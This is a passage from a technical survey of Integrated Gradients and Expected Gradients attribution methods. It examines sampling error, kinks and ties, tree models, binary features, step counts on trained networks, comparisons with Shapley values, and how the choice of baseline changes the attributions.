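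IG can also change abruptly when the input crosses the kink. For the baseline $(0,0)$, IG gives $(1, 0)$ at the input $(1, 0.99)$ but $(0, 1.01)$ at $(1, 1.01)$, so a small change in the second feature moves all the credit from the first feature to the second. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the gradient is Lipschitz with constant $L$. If the partial derivative for feature $i$ is also at most $M$ in absolute value, and the feature's range has length $R_i$, then $\mathrm{IG}_i$ changes by at most $M + R_iL/2$ times the distance that the input moves.

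### Random baselines and tied values

EG avoids lines that run along kinks if the baselines have a continuous density. For any fixed $\alpha < 1$, the point $(1-\alpha)b + \alpha x$ is a shrunken and shifted copy of $b$, so it has a density too. The kinks have zero volume, so the point lies on one with probability zero. Averaging over $\alpha$ shows that, with probability one, the line from a random baseline meets the kinks only in a set of length zero.

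For the maximum with input $(1,1)$ and uniform baselines on the unit square, IG gives $(1-b_1, 0)$ if $b_1 > b_2$ and $(0, 1-b_2)$ if $b_2 > b_1$. The EG value is $1/6$ for each feature, whatever the value of $s$. This equals the random-baseline Shapley value because the features are interchangeable, although IG and baseline Shapley differ for almost every individual baseline.

A background set of real data may contain many ties. Suppose its four rows are $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. With input $(1,1)$, the last three rows contribute nothing, because the output is already 1 there and the feature that changes doesn't affect it. The row $(0,0)$ contributes $(s, 1-s)$, so the EG value is $(s/4, (1-s)/4)$. How the attribution is split between the two features depends entirely on the software's rule for ties, and more draws don't change that. Such ties can come from survey answers on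 a short scale, or from flat patches of an image in a network with max-pooling, a layer that keeps the largest value in each small window.

Adding a little independent noise to the baselines breaks the ties at random. In this example, noise with the same continuous distribution for both features brings the attributions close to $1/8$ each, which is the random-baseline Shapley value. The noise requires no extra gradient evaluations, but it changes $D$ slightly.

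Rounding in computer arithmetic can also produce ties. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) examines max-pooling at 16, 32 and 64 bits and identifies cases where the derivative is correct in exact arithmetic but wrong after rounding. An isolated tie of this kind affects only one EG draw, so it matters much less than a tie along a whole line.

### A steep rise in the middle of the line

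A model can be perfectly smooth and still be hard to sample. Take one feature, baseline 0, input 1 and

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - 1/2)/\varepsilon}},$$

a sigmoid whose width is set by $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$ the output rises from almost 0 to almost 1, so the attribution is almost exactly 1. A draw at position $\alpha$ returns the slope $f'(\alpha)$. Write $p = f(\alpha)$, so that the slope is $p(1-p)/\varepsilon$. The mean square of a draw is then

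$$\int_0^1 f'(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha \approx \frac1\varepsilon\int_0^1 p(1-p)\,dp = \frac{1}{6\varepsilon},$$

and subtracting the squared mean gives a variance of about $1/(6\varepsilon) - 1$.

| Width $\varepsilon$ | Variance of one draw | Standard error with 200 draws | Draws for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 280 |
| 0.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 | 6,300 |
| 0.001 | 166 | 0.91 | 66,000 |

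The variance is finite for every $\varepsilon > 0$, so the estimate converges at the usual rate, but the constant is large. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, nearly all of the rise happens in the middle tenth of the line. With Captum's default of five draws, the probability that they all miss that tenth is $0.9^5 = 0.59$. When they do, the estimate is usually close to zero, and so is the standard error computed from the draws, so a very wrong estimate looks precise. The error is visible in the completeness residual here, because the only attribution is near 0 while the output rises by 1.

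Random baselines don't solve the problem. If $b$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the EG value is about $1/2$ and the variance is about $1/(16\varepsilon) - 1/4$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, reaching a standard error of 0.05 still takes about 2,400 draws.

Spreading the positions evenly works much better than plain sampling, at least for a single baseline. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one random position in each of 100 equal bins gives a standard error of 0.052. Plain sampling needs about 5,800 draws to match that. The bins have to be about as narrow as the rise, so the user needs some idea of how steep the model is.

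### Step functions and trees

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the sigmoid becomes a step from 0 to 1 at $x = 1/2$. The attribution is close to 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$, but the variance of the draws grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For the step itself, the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, which a random position hits with probability zero, so every draw is zero. The estimate and its standard error are then zero for any $N$. The estimator therefore converges to zero, which violates completeness because the output rises by 1.

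A decision tree is a step function, because it compares one feature at a time with a threshold and returns a constant for each combination of results. Random forests and boosted trees add up many such functions. The gradient is zero almost everywhere for all of these models, and also for a model that outputs a hard decision, such as "approve" or "reject", instead of a score.

For a model made only of trees, TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to compute exact Shapley values efficiently, without gradients. Gradient-style methods are of more interest for mixed models, such as a neural network that takes a forest's output as one of its inputs.

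One simple option is to replace derivatives with differences in output. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* proposes this for continuous functions with kinks. The method divides the line into $R$ equal steps. At the start of each step, it moves only feature $i$ ahead by one step and records the change in output. The attribution of feature $i$ is the sum of these changes, and computing the attributions of all $d$ features takes $R(d+1)$ model evaluations.

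For the one-feature step function, the differences correctly add up to 1. They can add up to the wrong total when two features cross their thresholds in the same step. If the output is 1 only when both features exceed $1/2$, and both move from 0 to 1, then moving either feature alone changes nothing, so both get an attribution of 0. If the output is 1 when at least one feature exceeds $1/2$, both get 1, and the attributions sum to 2.

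### Generalized Integrated Gradients

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, handle the jumps separately. They worked at ZestFinance, a company concerned with loan decisions, where lenders must explain individual rejections. Their method, GIG, compares two inputs in four steps:

1. List every threshold in the trees, and find the positions at which the line from $b$ to $x$ crosses one.
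2. Between crossings, integrate the gradient as in IG. For a model made only of trees, this part is zero.
3. At each crossing, measure the jump in output. If the line crosses a single threshold there, give the whole jump to the feature that the threshold concerns.
4. If the line crosses the thresholds of $q$ features at the same point, evaluate the model in each of the $2^q$ regions around that point, and divide the jump by the Shapley formula.

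Restoring completeness takes more computation. The number of evaluations in step 4 is exponential in $q$, but Merrill and colleagues report that typically no more than a few crossings in a thousand involve more than one threshold. More often, the computation is heavy because there are many crossings. A tree of depth 6 has up to 63 splits, so 50 such trees can have 3,150 thresholds and need nearly as many evaluations for a single baseline. For comparison, one random order in a direct Shapley estimate with 40 features takes 41 evaluations.

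GIG extends IG, so it also only approximates baseline Shapley values. Suppose a lender approves an application only if income exceeds 0.3 and savings exceed 0.6, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, income crosses its threshold first, but the output doesn't change until savings cross theirs. GIG therefore gives savings all the credit, while baseline Shapley splits it equally between income and savings.

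| Baselines | GIG: income, savings | Shapley: income, savings |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ only | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Uniform on the unit square | 0.146, 0.574 | 0.21, 0.51 |

Averaging over uniform baselines reduces the gap from 0.5 to 0.064, partly because the methods agree when a baseline already meets one of the two conditions, as many of these do.

Merrill and colleagues prove that GIG is the only method that satisfies their axioms, and they regard Shapley-based explanations as arbitrary because someone has to decide what an absent feature means. But one of their axioms requires the attributions to depend only on the model's values close to the path. Baseline Shapley evaluates the model at the corners of the box, so this axiom excludes it. The uniqueness result is therefore a reason to prefer GIG only if one accepts that axiom.

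The proof covers jumps at thresholds on single features, such as the splits in ordinary trees. It doesn't extend to slanted boundaries, such as a rule that compares the sum of two features with a threshold. The experiments mainly check that the method behaves sensibly. In one, boosted trees were trained on a two-feature data set with a third feature added. The third feature got almost no credit when it was random noise and all of the credit when it was a copy of the label.

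### Smooth surrogates for trees

Another approach is to replace each step in a tree with a narrow sigmoid and apply EG to the smoothed model. If the line never crosses two thresholds at once, the attributions approach those of GIG as the sigmoid's width $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Narrowing the sigmoid reduces the change in the model's predictions but brings back the variance of order $1/\varepsilon$, so the user has to balance these two errors.

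The form of the smoothing matters too. Merrill and colleagues point out that different sequences of smooth functions can approach the same step and still lead to different attributions. For example, take a step in $x_1$ at $1/2$ that ignores $x_2$, and approximate it with

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{x_1 - 1/2}{\varepsilon} + \tanh\frac{x_2 - 1/2}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard sigmoid. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this approaches the step everywhere except at $x_1 = 1/2$. Yet on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, feature 2 gets an attribution of about 0.35 for every small $\varepsilon$.

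Merrill and colleagues avoid this by using only approximations that stay constant parallel to the boundary, such as a separate sigmoid for each threshold. A neural network trained to imitate the trees is not guaranteed to have this property. Its predictions can match theirs almost everywhere, while attributions computed from its gradients give credit to a feature that the trees never use.

### Binary inputs

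Binary features cause a different problem, because the line passes through values that never occur. If a house either has a lift or doesn't, IG evaluates the model at houses with 0.4 of a lift. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* compares three ways to handle $m$ binary features:

| Method | What it does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Casting | Treats each binary feature as a number between 0 and 1 | None beyond ordinary IG |
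| Interpolating | Replaces the model between binary values with its multilinear interpolation | $2^m$ model evaluations at each position |
| Jumping | Switches each binary feature from its old value to its new one at a chosen position | Up to $m!$ orders if all the features jump at the same position |

Casting is simple, but its result depends on meaningless model outputs. If $x_2$ is binary, the functions $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2^2$ are identical for every input that can occur. Casting still gives them different attributions, as IG does for continuous features. Interpolating gives each feature $1/2$ for both functions when the features move from 0 to 1. Jumping also gives both functions the same attributions, but feature 2's attribution equals the jump position $\tau$.

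Sampling avoids the exponential computation that exact calculation requires. Each draw picks a position $\alpha$, moves the continuous features a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $b$ to $x$, and independently sets each binary feature to its value in $x$ with probability $\alpha$ and to its value in $b$ otherwise. One gradient gives the terms for the continuous features, and the term for each binary feature is the change in output when that feature alone switches from its value in $b$ to its value in $x$. Averaging these terms over draws gives unbiased attributions for the interpolated model, because the derivative of a multilinear interpolation is the expected value of such a difference. Their expected value is also the average result when each binary feature jumps at an independent, uniformly random position. Each draw takes one gradient and at most $m + 1$ model evaluations.

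*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* recommends casting because it is fast, and tests it on house prices in Bangalore, with 36 binary features and two continuous ones. Its insertion and deletion tests score how quickly the prediction changes. On 391 held-out houses, Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling subsets of features, scored 0.628 for insertion and 0.423 for deletion. IG with casting scored 0.572 and 0.422, and random orders scored close to zero in both tests. IG used 500 points on each line, and Kernel SHAP used 120,000 samples.

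Casting therefore preserved most of the ranking. The experiment can't show how much of the remaining difference comes from casting, because IG and Shapley values also differ for continuous features. It didn't include interpolating or jumping, which would have separated the two effects.

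## How fast estimates settle on trained networks

For a formula such as $x_1x_2^2$, we know the exact attribution and can calculate the error of any estimate. For a trained network, researchers usually have to compare an estimate with a longer run of the same method, with the change in output that the attributions should add up to, or with a Shapley estimate from many sampled feature orders. The first two comparisons check whether an estimate is near its own limit, while the third, which takes far more computation, checks whether it is near the Shapley value.

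### Background samples for Expected Gradients

Erion and colleagues varied the number of background samples on a synthetic data set with 1,000 samples. They used the attributions computed from all 1,000 as the reference and found that EG had settled by 100 to 200 samples. The SHAP library's default of 200 draws is at the top of this range.

This test measures the distance to EG's own limit, but the reference comes from the same 1,000 samples. Suppose each sample supplies one independent draw with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a smaller run uses $n$ of the 1,000 draws in the reference. The typical difference between the two runs is

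$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac1n - \frac1{1000}},$$

while the typical distance from the smaller run to the exact EG value is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. With 200 draws, the comparison understates the error by only 11 per cent. With all 1,000 it reports an error of zero, although the true error is still 45 per cent of what it was with 200. The test therefore can't show how accurate the reference is, or whether another 1,000 samples from the same population would give the same attributions.

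Whether an estimate has settled also depends on how one reads the error curve. An error that falls as $1/\sqrt n$ drops steeply over the first few dozen draws and then looks nearly flat, but halving the error left at 200 draws takes 800 draws in total. In the earlier example with $x_1x_2^2$ and uniform baselines, the standard error after 200 draws was about 6 per cent of feature 1's attribution.

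Erion and colleagues also compared EG with IG on 18 benchmarks. They used synthetic data with correlated features, with 900 samples for training and 100 for testing. Each benchmark keeps or removes features in the order of their attributions and replaces the missing values with mean, resampled or imputed ones. Each cell gives the EG score followed by the IG score, and higher scores are better.

| Features kept or removed | Mean values | Resampled values | Imputed values |
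|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive | 3.731 / 3.667 | 3.800 / 3.736 | 3.973 / 3.920 |
| Keep negative | 3.615 / 3.543 | 3.551 / 3.476 | 3.873 / 3.808 |
| Keep absolute | 0.906 / 0.905 | 0.903 / 0.899 | 0.919 / 0.920 |
| Remove positive | 3.612 / 3.539 | 3.575 / 3.503 | 3.525 / 3.365 |
| Remove negative | 3.759 / 3.687 | 3.830 / 3.754 | 3.683 / 3.543 |
| Remove absolute | 0.897 / 0.872 | 0.885 / 0.859 | 0.880 / 0.822 |

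EG scores higher on 17 of the 18 benchmarks, by at most 7 per cent. Erion and colleagues give a p-value of $7.2\times10^{-5}$, which is the probability of at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. But the benchmarks all use the same data and attributions, and many differ only in how they fill in masked features, so they aren't independent and the p-value overstates the evidence. The scores also depend mainly on how well a method ranks the features, so they don't measure the distance to either limit.

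*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) compared EG from a single draw with IG from 128 steps on four similar benchmarks, using AlexNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. On the test that keeps the pixels with positive attributions, random attributions scored 3.68, one draw of EG 4.92 and IG 7.57. Across the four tests, EG's improvement over random attributions was between 11 and 57 per cent of IG's. Some of the shortfall may come from EG's different baselines rather than from sampling error.

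Hesse and colleagues also repeated the mortality experiment of Erion and colleagues, which penalizes attributions during training. They used data from a US health survey with 118 attributes per person and averaged the results over 200 training sets of 100 people each. Predictions improved as the number of EG draws per example increased. With about 32 draws, they matched those of a competing method that computes IG exactly for networks without bias terms, the constants that each layer normally adds. Hesse and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty for one draw and kept it for larger numbers, so the experiment may understate the benefit of extra draws. It measures how well the trained model predicts, which can stop improving before the attributions are accurate.

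Such training can be slow. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues measured 1.12 seconds per training iteration with 32 EG draws, compared with 0.0086 seconds for their exact method. EG also used more memory, 14.57 GB compared with 4.21 GB.

### Steps along the path: results before 2025

Sundararajan and colleagues advised in 2017 using 20 to 300 steps. Hesse and colleagues looked for a suitable number for AlexNet on the ImageNet validation images. They computed IG with step counts that doubled from 1 to 256, and measured the error as the mean absolute difference from IG with 300 steps. They judged that IG had converged at about 128 steps.

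They chose 300 steps because it was the upper end of the 2017 advice, so the experiment assumes that 300 steps are enough. If the error falls as $1/k$, the difference between the estimates at 128 and 300 steps is only 57 per cent of the true error at 128, and the difference between those at 256 and 300 is 15 per cent of the true error at 256. The measured difference from the 300-step estimate must approach zero as the number of steps nears 300, whether or not IG has converged there.

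Hesse and colleagues assume that 128 steps are enough for EG too, but they plot only IG. The IG result doesn't apply to EG, because EG also has to average over baselines. With 128 independent draws, the standard error of EG is still 9 per cent of the standard deviation of a single draw.

In the same paper, Hesse and colleagues measured how inaccurate a single step can be. Multiplying each input value by its partial derivative at $x$ is the same as computing IG from a zero baseline with one right-endpoint step. They compared this product with numerical IG and found that the relative difference, averaged over all input values, was 79.0 per cent for AlexNet, 97.8 per cent for VGG16 and 93.8 per cent for ResNet-50.

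When Hesse and colleagues removed the bias terms and trained the networks again, the differences fell to 1.2, 0.4 and 0.0 per cent, and the networks lost at most 1.4 percentage points of top-5 accuracy. Without bias terms, these networks satisfy $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ for every positive $\alpha$, so the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from zero to $x$, except at zero, and one step gives the exact integral. They attribute the remaining differences to numerical integration, but with a constant gradient the differences are more likely to come from rounding or from evaluating the gradient at zero, where every ReLU is at its kink. The experiment confirms the formula for networks without bias terms, but it can't show how many steps an ordinary network needs.

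Swain and Singhi measured the completeness error on about 40,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. On InceptionV3, plain IG with 128 equally spaced positions still had a relative error of 6.6 per cent, so it failed the 5 per cent test from the original IG paper. They also applied their RiemannOpt positions to Blur IG, which starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, and to Guided IG, whose path depends on the model's gradients.

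| Relative completeness error | 16 points | 32 points | 64 points | 128 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur IG, equally spaced | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.268 | 0.114 |
| Blur IG, RiemannOpt | 0.269 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG, equally spaced | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.725 | 0.612 |
| Guided IG, RiemannOpt | 0.666 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.610 |

The gain is largest for Blur IG, where 16 chosen points do as well as 64 equally spaced ones. The claim that RiemannOpt can cut computation fourfold is based on this result. Swain and Singhi also describe Guided IG with 16 chosen points as matching Guided IG with 128 ordinary ones, but both errors are very large (0.666 and 0.612). Guided IG barely converges over this range. In practice its path depends on the number and location of the points, so adding points also changes the integral being approximated.

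Exact integration is possible for networks made only of piecewise-linear parts. Swain and Singhi cite an earlier method, ExactLine, that finds every linear region on the path, but they say it needs about 14,000 gradients per image for large models. It also doesn't apply to networks with attention or certain normalisation layers.

### Newer step counts

Language models seem to need more steps than the older image classifiers. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used IG to find the words that most influenced a model's answer, with the embedding of the end-of-text token as the baseline. They measured the completeness residual at nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of three reasoning data sets.

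For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the residual changed little beyond about 500 steps. For Qwen it fell more slowly and varied more, so Wang and Atanasova used 1,000 steps. They suggest that architecture may explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

Their application uses only the five highest-scoring words, and a ranking can settle before the scores do. But they take the absolute value of each token's attribution before adding up the scores, so integration errors of opposite sign, which can cancel in the completeness residual, don't cancel in these scores. The residual therefore doesn't determine how many steps are needed to identify the top five words.

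Smaller networks can need far fewer steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* used 64 steps for a network with three hidden layers, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It compared route contributions with their values at 512 steps, using 1,012 images of the digit 3 and a black baseline. At 64 steps, the differences were at most a hundredth of a typical route's contribution. For most images, the lists of the 10, 100 and 1,000 strongest routes also overlapped by more than 90 per cent with those at 512 steps.

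The results for 8 and 16 steps are less reliable. Every route had a contribution of exactly zero for 179 images at 8 steps and for 38 images at 16 steps, probably because none of the integration points fell on the part of the line where the routes were active. The comparison of rankings leaves these images out, which makes the agreement at 8 and 16 steps look better than it was.

The same paper used 512 steps for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with the mean ImageNet image as the baseline. For 50 images of pill bottles, the completeness error of the average attribution was 1.8 per cent at 128 steps, 0.9 per cent at 256 and 0.2 per cent at 512. At 512 steps it was 0.05 per cent for mailbags and 1.1 per cent, about 20 times as large, for convertibles. The error for a single image may be larger than these class-average errors, because errors of opposite sign on different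 images can cancel in the average.

### Why the step counts differ

| Network | Reference | Error measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2021) | 300 steps | Mean absolute difference in attributions | Judged converged at 128 |
| InceptionV3 (2024) | Change in output | Relative completeness error | 6.6 per cent at 128 |
| Falcon, Llama, Mistral (2025) | Change in output | Completeness residual | Little change after 500 |
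| Qwen (2025) | Change in output | Completeness residual | Slower, given 1,000 |
| MNIST network (2026) | 512 steps | Change in route contributions and overlap of rankings | Judged sufficient at 64 |
| ViT-B/16 (2026) | Change in output | Completeness error of a class average | 0.05 to 1.1 per cent at 512 |

Part of the spread comes from the networks, because the gradient changes more sharply along the line in some models than in others. In InceptionV3, for example, it changes sharply near the baseline.

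The error measures aren't interchangeable either. Comparing an estimate with a longer run can detect errors that cancel in the completeness check, but only if the longer run uses many more steps than the estimate. If the error falls as $1/k$, comparing a 64-step estimate with a 512-step reference misses an eighth of the estimate's error, whereas comparing a 128-step estimate with a 300-step reference misses 43 per cent.

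The integration rule and the tolerance can matter even more than the model. For the integral of $\alpha^2$ from 0 to 1, these are the smallest numbers of bins that keep the relative error within each tolerance:

| Tolerance | Right sum | Midpoint rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 31 | 3 |
| 1 per cent | 151 | 5 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,501 | 16 |

The function is the same in every cell, yet the step count ranges from 3 to 1,501. A published step count is therefore only a starting point for another network, even one of the same type.

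### Distance to the Shapley value on Fashion MNIST

None of the experiments with path steps shows whether IG is close to a Shapley value. Schut and colleagues measured this directly on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing with 784 pixels each. Their model was a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. For 40 random images, they estimated baseline Shapley from 10,000 sampled orders and used the result as the reference $r$. They then measured the relative squared error of an attribution map $a$:

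$$\frac{\|a - r\|^2}{\|r\|^2}.$$

They varied the number of groups of pixels that move from the baseline to the input together. With one group, which is IG, the average error relative to the Shapley estimate stayed above 1.1 however many samples they used. This is worse than a map of all zeros, which would score exactly 1. With eight or more groups, the error was very close to zero after 10,000 iterations.

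The two maps could still highlight many of the same pixels despite a relative squared error of 1.1. If the IG map equals the Shapley map plus a deviation that is uncorrelated with it, that error corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.69. But anyone who used IG's numbers as Shapley values would make large errors.

The reference is a sampled estimate, so Schut and colleagues checked it with a second, independent run of 10,000 orders. The two runs gave almost identical results, so sampling noise can't explain IG's error. The improvement with eight groups also fits the earlier theory, which predicts that if only pairs of pixels interacted, eight groups would reduce the squared error to about 1.5 per cent of IG's, or from 1.1 to about 0.02.

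This experiment uses one fixed baseline, so it measures the gap only for IG, and the gap for EG could be smaller or larger. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) describes EG as a bridge to Shapley values because it divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. This shows that EG attributions and Shapley values have the same total, but they could still differ for individual features. The paper's introductory example, $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, is additive, so EG and random-baseline Shapley agree on it exactly.

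### Runtimes and the evidence on ImageNet

Sampling baseline Shapley values directly becomes impractical for larger images. Schut and colleagues measured the time in seconds for one iteration (one random order) on an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card, averaged over 50 images.

| Method | Fashion MNIST | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 group (IG) | 0.0021 | 0.0206 | 0.0446 |
| 8 groups | 0.0138 | 0.2281 | 0.2794 |
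| 128 groups | 0.3954 | 3.7013 | 4.4809 |
| Sampled baseline Shapley | 0.3330 | 695.60 | 6,064.4 |

For ResNet50, an iteration with eight groups is about 3,000 times as fast as one of sampled baseline Shapley. Running 10,000 iterations for one image would take 38 minutes with eight groups and about 80 days with sampled baseline Shapley. For the vision transformer, sampled baseline Shapley would take nearly two years per image. On Fashion MNIST the speedup is much smaller, and an iteration with 128 groups is slower than one of sampled baseline Shapley. The table compares equal numbers of iterations, which don't necessarily give equal accuracy.

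Because of these runtimes, Schut and colleagues used only 100 Shapley orders per ImageNet image for ResNet50 (16 images) and 30 for the vision transformer (eight images). The expected squared distance between an estimate and an independent noisy reference is the sum of the squared difference between their limits, the variance of the estimate and the variance of the reference. More iterations reduce only the variance of the estimate. The measured errors leveled off above zero, as Schut and colleagues expected from such short reference runs. But with so few orders, we can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from noise in the reference and how much from a real difference between the methods.

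Their other reference was 10,000 iterations of their own method with 128 groups. This is much less noisy, but errors against it measure the distance to the limit for 128 groups. The errors were nearly the same for all group counts from 16 upwards on the vision transformer, and from 64 upwards on ResNet50. Their main comparison used eight groups, which is below both thresholds.

Even if the results stop changing as the number of groups grows, they may not have reached the Shapley value. For the earlier product $x_1^2x_2\cdots x_d$, feature 1 gets $2/(d+K)$ with $K$ groups. If $d = 150{,}528$, the number of colour values in a ResNet50 input, going from 64 to 128 groups changes this attribution by only 0.04 per cent, yet it is still almost twice the Shapley value. A real classifier is unlikely to behave like this product, but the ImageNet results suggest interactions among more than two features.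 With two groups, the squared error stayed above 1.1 on both networks. If only pairs interacted, this would be about a quarter of IG's squared error, so IG's would have to be above 4.4. If IG's squared error is lower than that, the gap must shrink more slowly than it does for pairs.

### Deletion scores

Schut and colleagues also compared the methods by deletion score. This test replaces features with their baseline values, starting with the highest attribution, and plots the model's confidence as it falls. The score is the area under that curve, so lower is better. They used about 1,000 images for each network and an all-zero baseline. Some rows show results with SmoothGrad's input noise added.

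| Method | Fashion MNIST | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 groups | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| 8 groups with SmoothGrad | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| IG | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Guided IG with SmoothGrad | 0.161 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Random order | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

The version with eight groups has the best score on every network, though Guided IG with SmoothGrad is almost level on the vision transformer. The eight-group version also used more computation than plain IG, running 1,024 iterations, or 8,192 gradients per image, while plain IG used 256. Extra steps might have improved IG's score somewhat.

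The deletion test also resembles the baseline Shapley calculation, because both evaluate the model at corners of the box between baseline and input, while IG uses only points on the diagonal. A low deletion score therefore partly reflects that a method evaluates the model on the same kind of input as the test.

The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Schut and colleagues repeated the ResNet50 comparison with every pairing of attribution and test baselines from five options: black, white, zero after normalisation, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. When the two baselines matched, eight groups always scored better than IG. When they differed, IG scored better in 8 of the 20 combinations. With a black baseline for the attributions and a white one for the test, IG scored 0.080 and eight groups scored 0.183.

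## What the converged number means: baselines and axioms

Suppose a lender scores applicants with $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings, both in suitable units. One applicant has $x = (5, 5)$ and a score of 15. For a linear model, a feature's EG value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline mean for that feature.

| Baselines | Mean baseline | EG: income | EG: savings | Sum |
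|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | (3, 1) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Approved applicants | (6, 4) | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Both rows are exact, and both equal the random-baseline Shapley values because the model is linear. Yet the estimate for income converges to 4 with the first set of baselines and to −2 with the second, and the lender can't determine which to report by taking more draws. The first row explains why the applicant scores above the average applicant, and the second explains why the same person scores slightly below the average approved applicant.

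### Fixed and neutral baselines

A single fixed baseline makes the comparison easy to state and gives the user some control. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant who was refused a loan. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets an attribution of zero, and the whole difference goes to features the applicant can change, such as education. This works for both IG and baseline Shapley. But someone has to choose the baseline and explain it, and sometimes no choice is compelling.

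A common criterion for choosing a baseline is that the model's output there should be neutral, for instance close to zero. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives two simple functions that show problems with this criterion. For $f(x) = x + 1$, the obvious baseline of $x = 0$ gives an output of 1 rather than 0. The cubic $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6$ is zero at 1, 2 and 3, so neutrality doesn't determine a single baseline.

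This ambiguity is harmless with a single feature, because completeness gives the same attribution from all three points, but it matters with several. Suppose the lender's cut-off is a score of 12. The inputs $(4,4)$, $(5,2)$ and $(6,0)$ all have this score, but as baselines they give the applicant attributions of $(2,1)$, $(0,3)$ and $(-2,5)$ respectively. Each pair sums to 3, the margin by which the applicant passes.

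The neutral inputs form a level set, here a straight line, and $D$ can be a distribution over the whole line. The attributions then sum to the same total for every baseline, and the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary neutral point. The user still has to decide how to spread the probability along the line. Weighting real applicants near the cut-off makes a different comparison from using only the neutral point closest to $x$, which would give $(2.4, 0.6)$.

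*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats choosing a baseline for images as choosing what a missing pixel means. It considers both constant baselines and distributions, and discusses why baselines are still hard to compare quantitatively. Deletion scores don't resolve this difficulty, because a deletion test also requires choosing values to replace the deleted pixels.

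### The training data and conditional distributions

Using the training data as $D$ avoids the search for a neutral input. The attributions then explain the difference from the average prediction, and every baseline is a real example. But the points between a baseline and the input may not be realistic; the midpoint between two photographs, for example, is a blend of both.

The baselines must be intact rows of the data. Sundararajan and Najmi take $f(x) = x_1x_2$ with input $(1,1)$ and data in which $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are equally common. With these rows as baselines, EG gives each feature $1/4$. Shuffling each column separately makes all four combinations of 0 and 1 equally common, and each feature then gets $3/8$. Shuffling keeps the same values in each column but lowers the average output from 0.5 to 0.25.

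Conditional SHAP avoids unrealistic combinations of features by sampling values for the absent features conditional on the present ones. Its attributions measure how much the expected prediction changes when one learns a feature's value. They can help show whether a model's predictions are related to gender even if the model doesn't use gender.

But an unused feature can receive credit, as in the earlier example with $x_2^2$, and this misleads someone who wants to know which features the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to ten features from 442 patients. The model used only three of the features. The conditional version gave non-zero attributions to the other seven, while baseline Shapley gave them zero.

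A second problem is sparse data. If no other patient shares any of the input's exact values, learning a single feature identifies the patient. The first feature in each order gets the whole difference in output, and averaging over orders gives all ten features the same attribution. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Treating patients as matching when their values are close prevents it, but the attributions then depend on how close the values must be.

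The conditional version can even reverse the direction of an effect. In another of their examples, $f(x) = 100x_1 + x_2$, and the data are $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in equal numbers. Feature 2 gets about 16.1 at the input $(1,0)$ and about $-7.9$ at $(1,1)$, although raising $x_2$ raises the output. This happens because $x_2 = 0$ occurs only with $x_1 = 1$ in this data, so conditioning on $x_2 = 0$ raises the expected output. EG gives feature 2 $-0.67$ at $(1,0)$ and $0.33$ at $(1,1)$.

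If the features are independent in $D$, the conditional and marginal Shapley values are equal. Restricting EG's baselines to similar people, such as applicants of the same age, doesn't make EG give credit to features the model doesn't use. The same restricted $D$ applies to every feature, and a feature whose partial derivative is zero everywhere still gets an attribution of zero.

### Baselines that depend on the input

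EG gives every baseline drawn from $D$ the same weight. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, argue that some baselines give better explanations than others and should get more weight. For each baseline, they rank the features by IG attribution and count how many of the top ones they must mask to halve the model's score. The baseline's weight is inversely proportional to this count.

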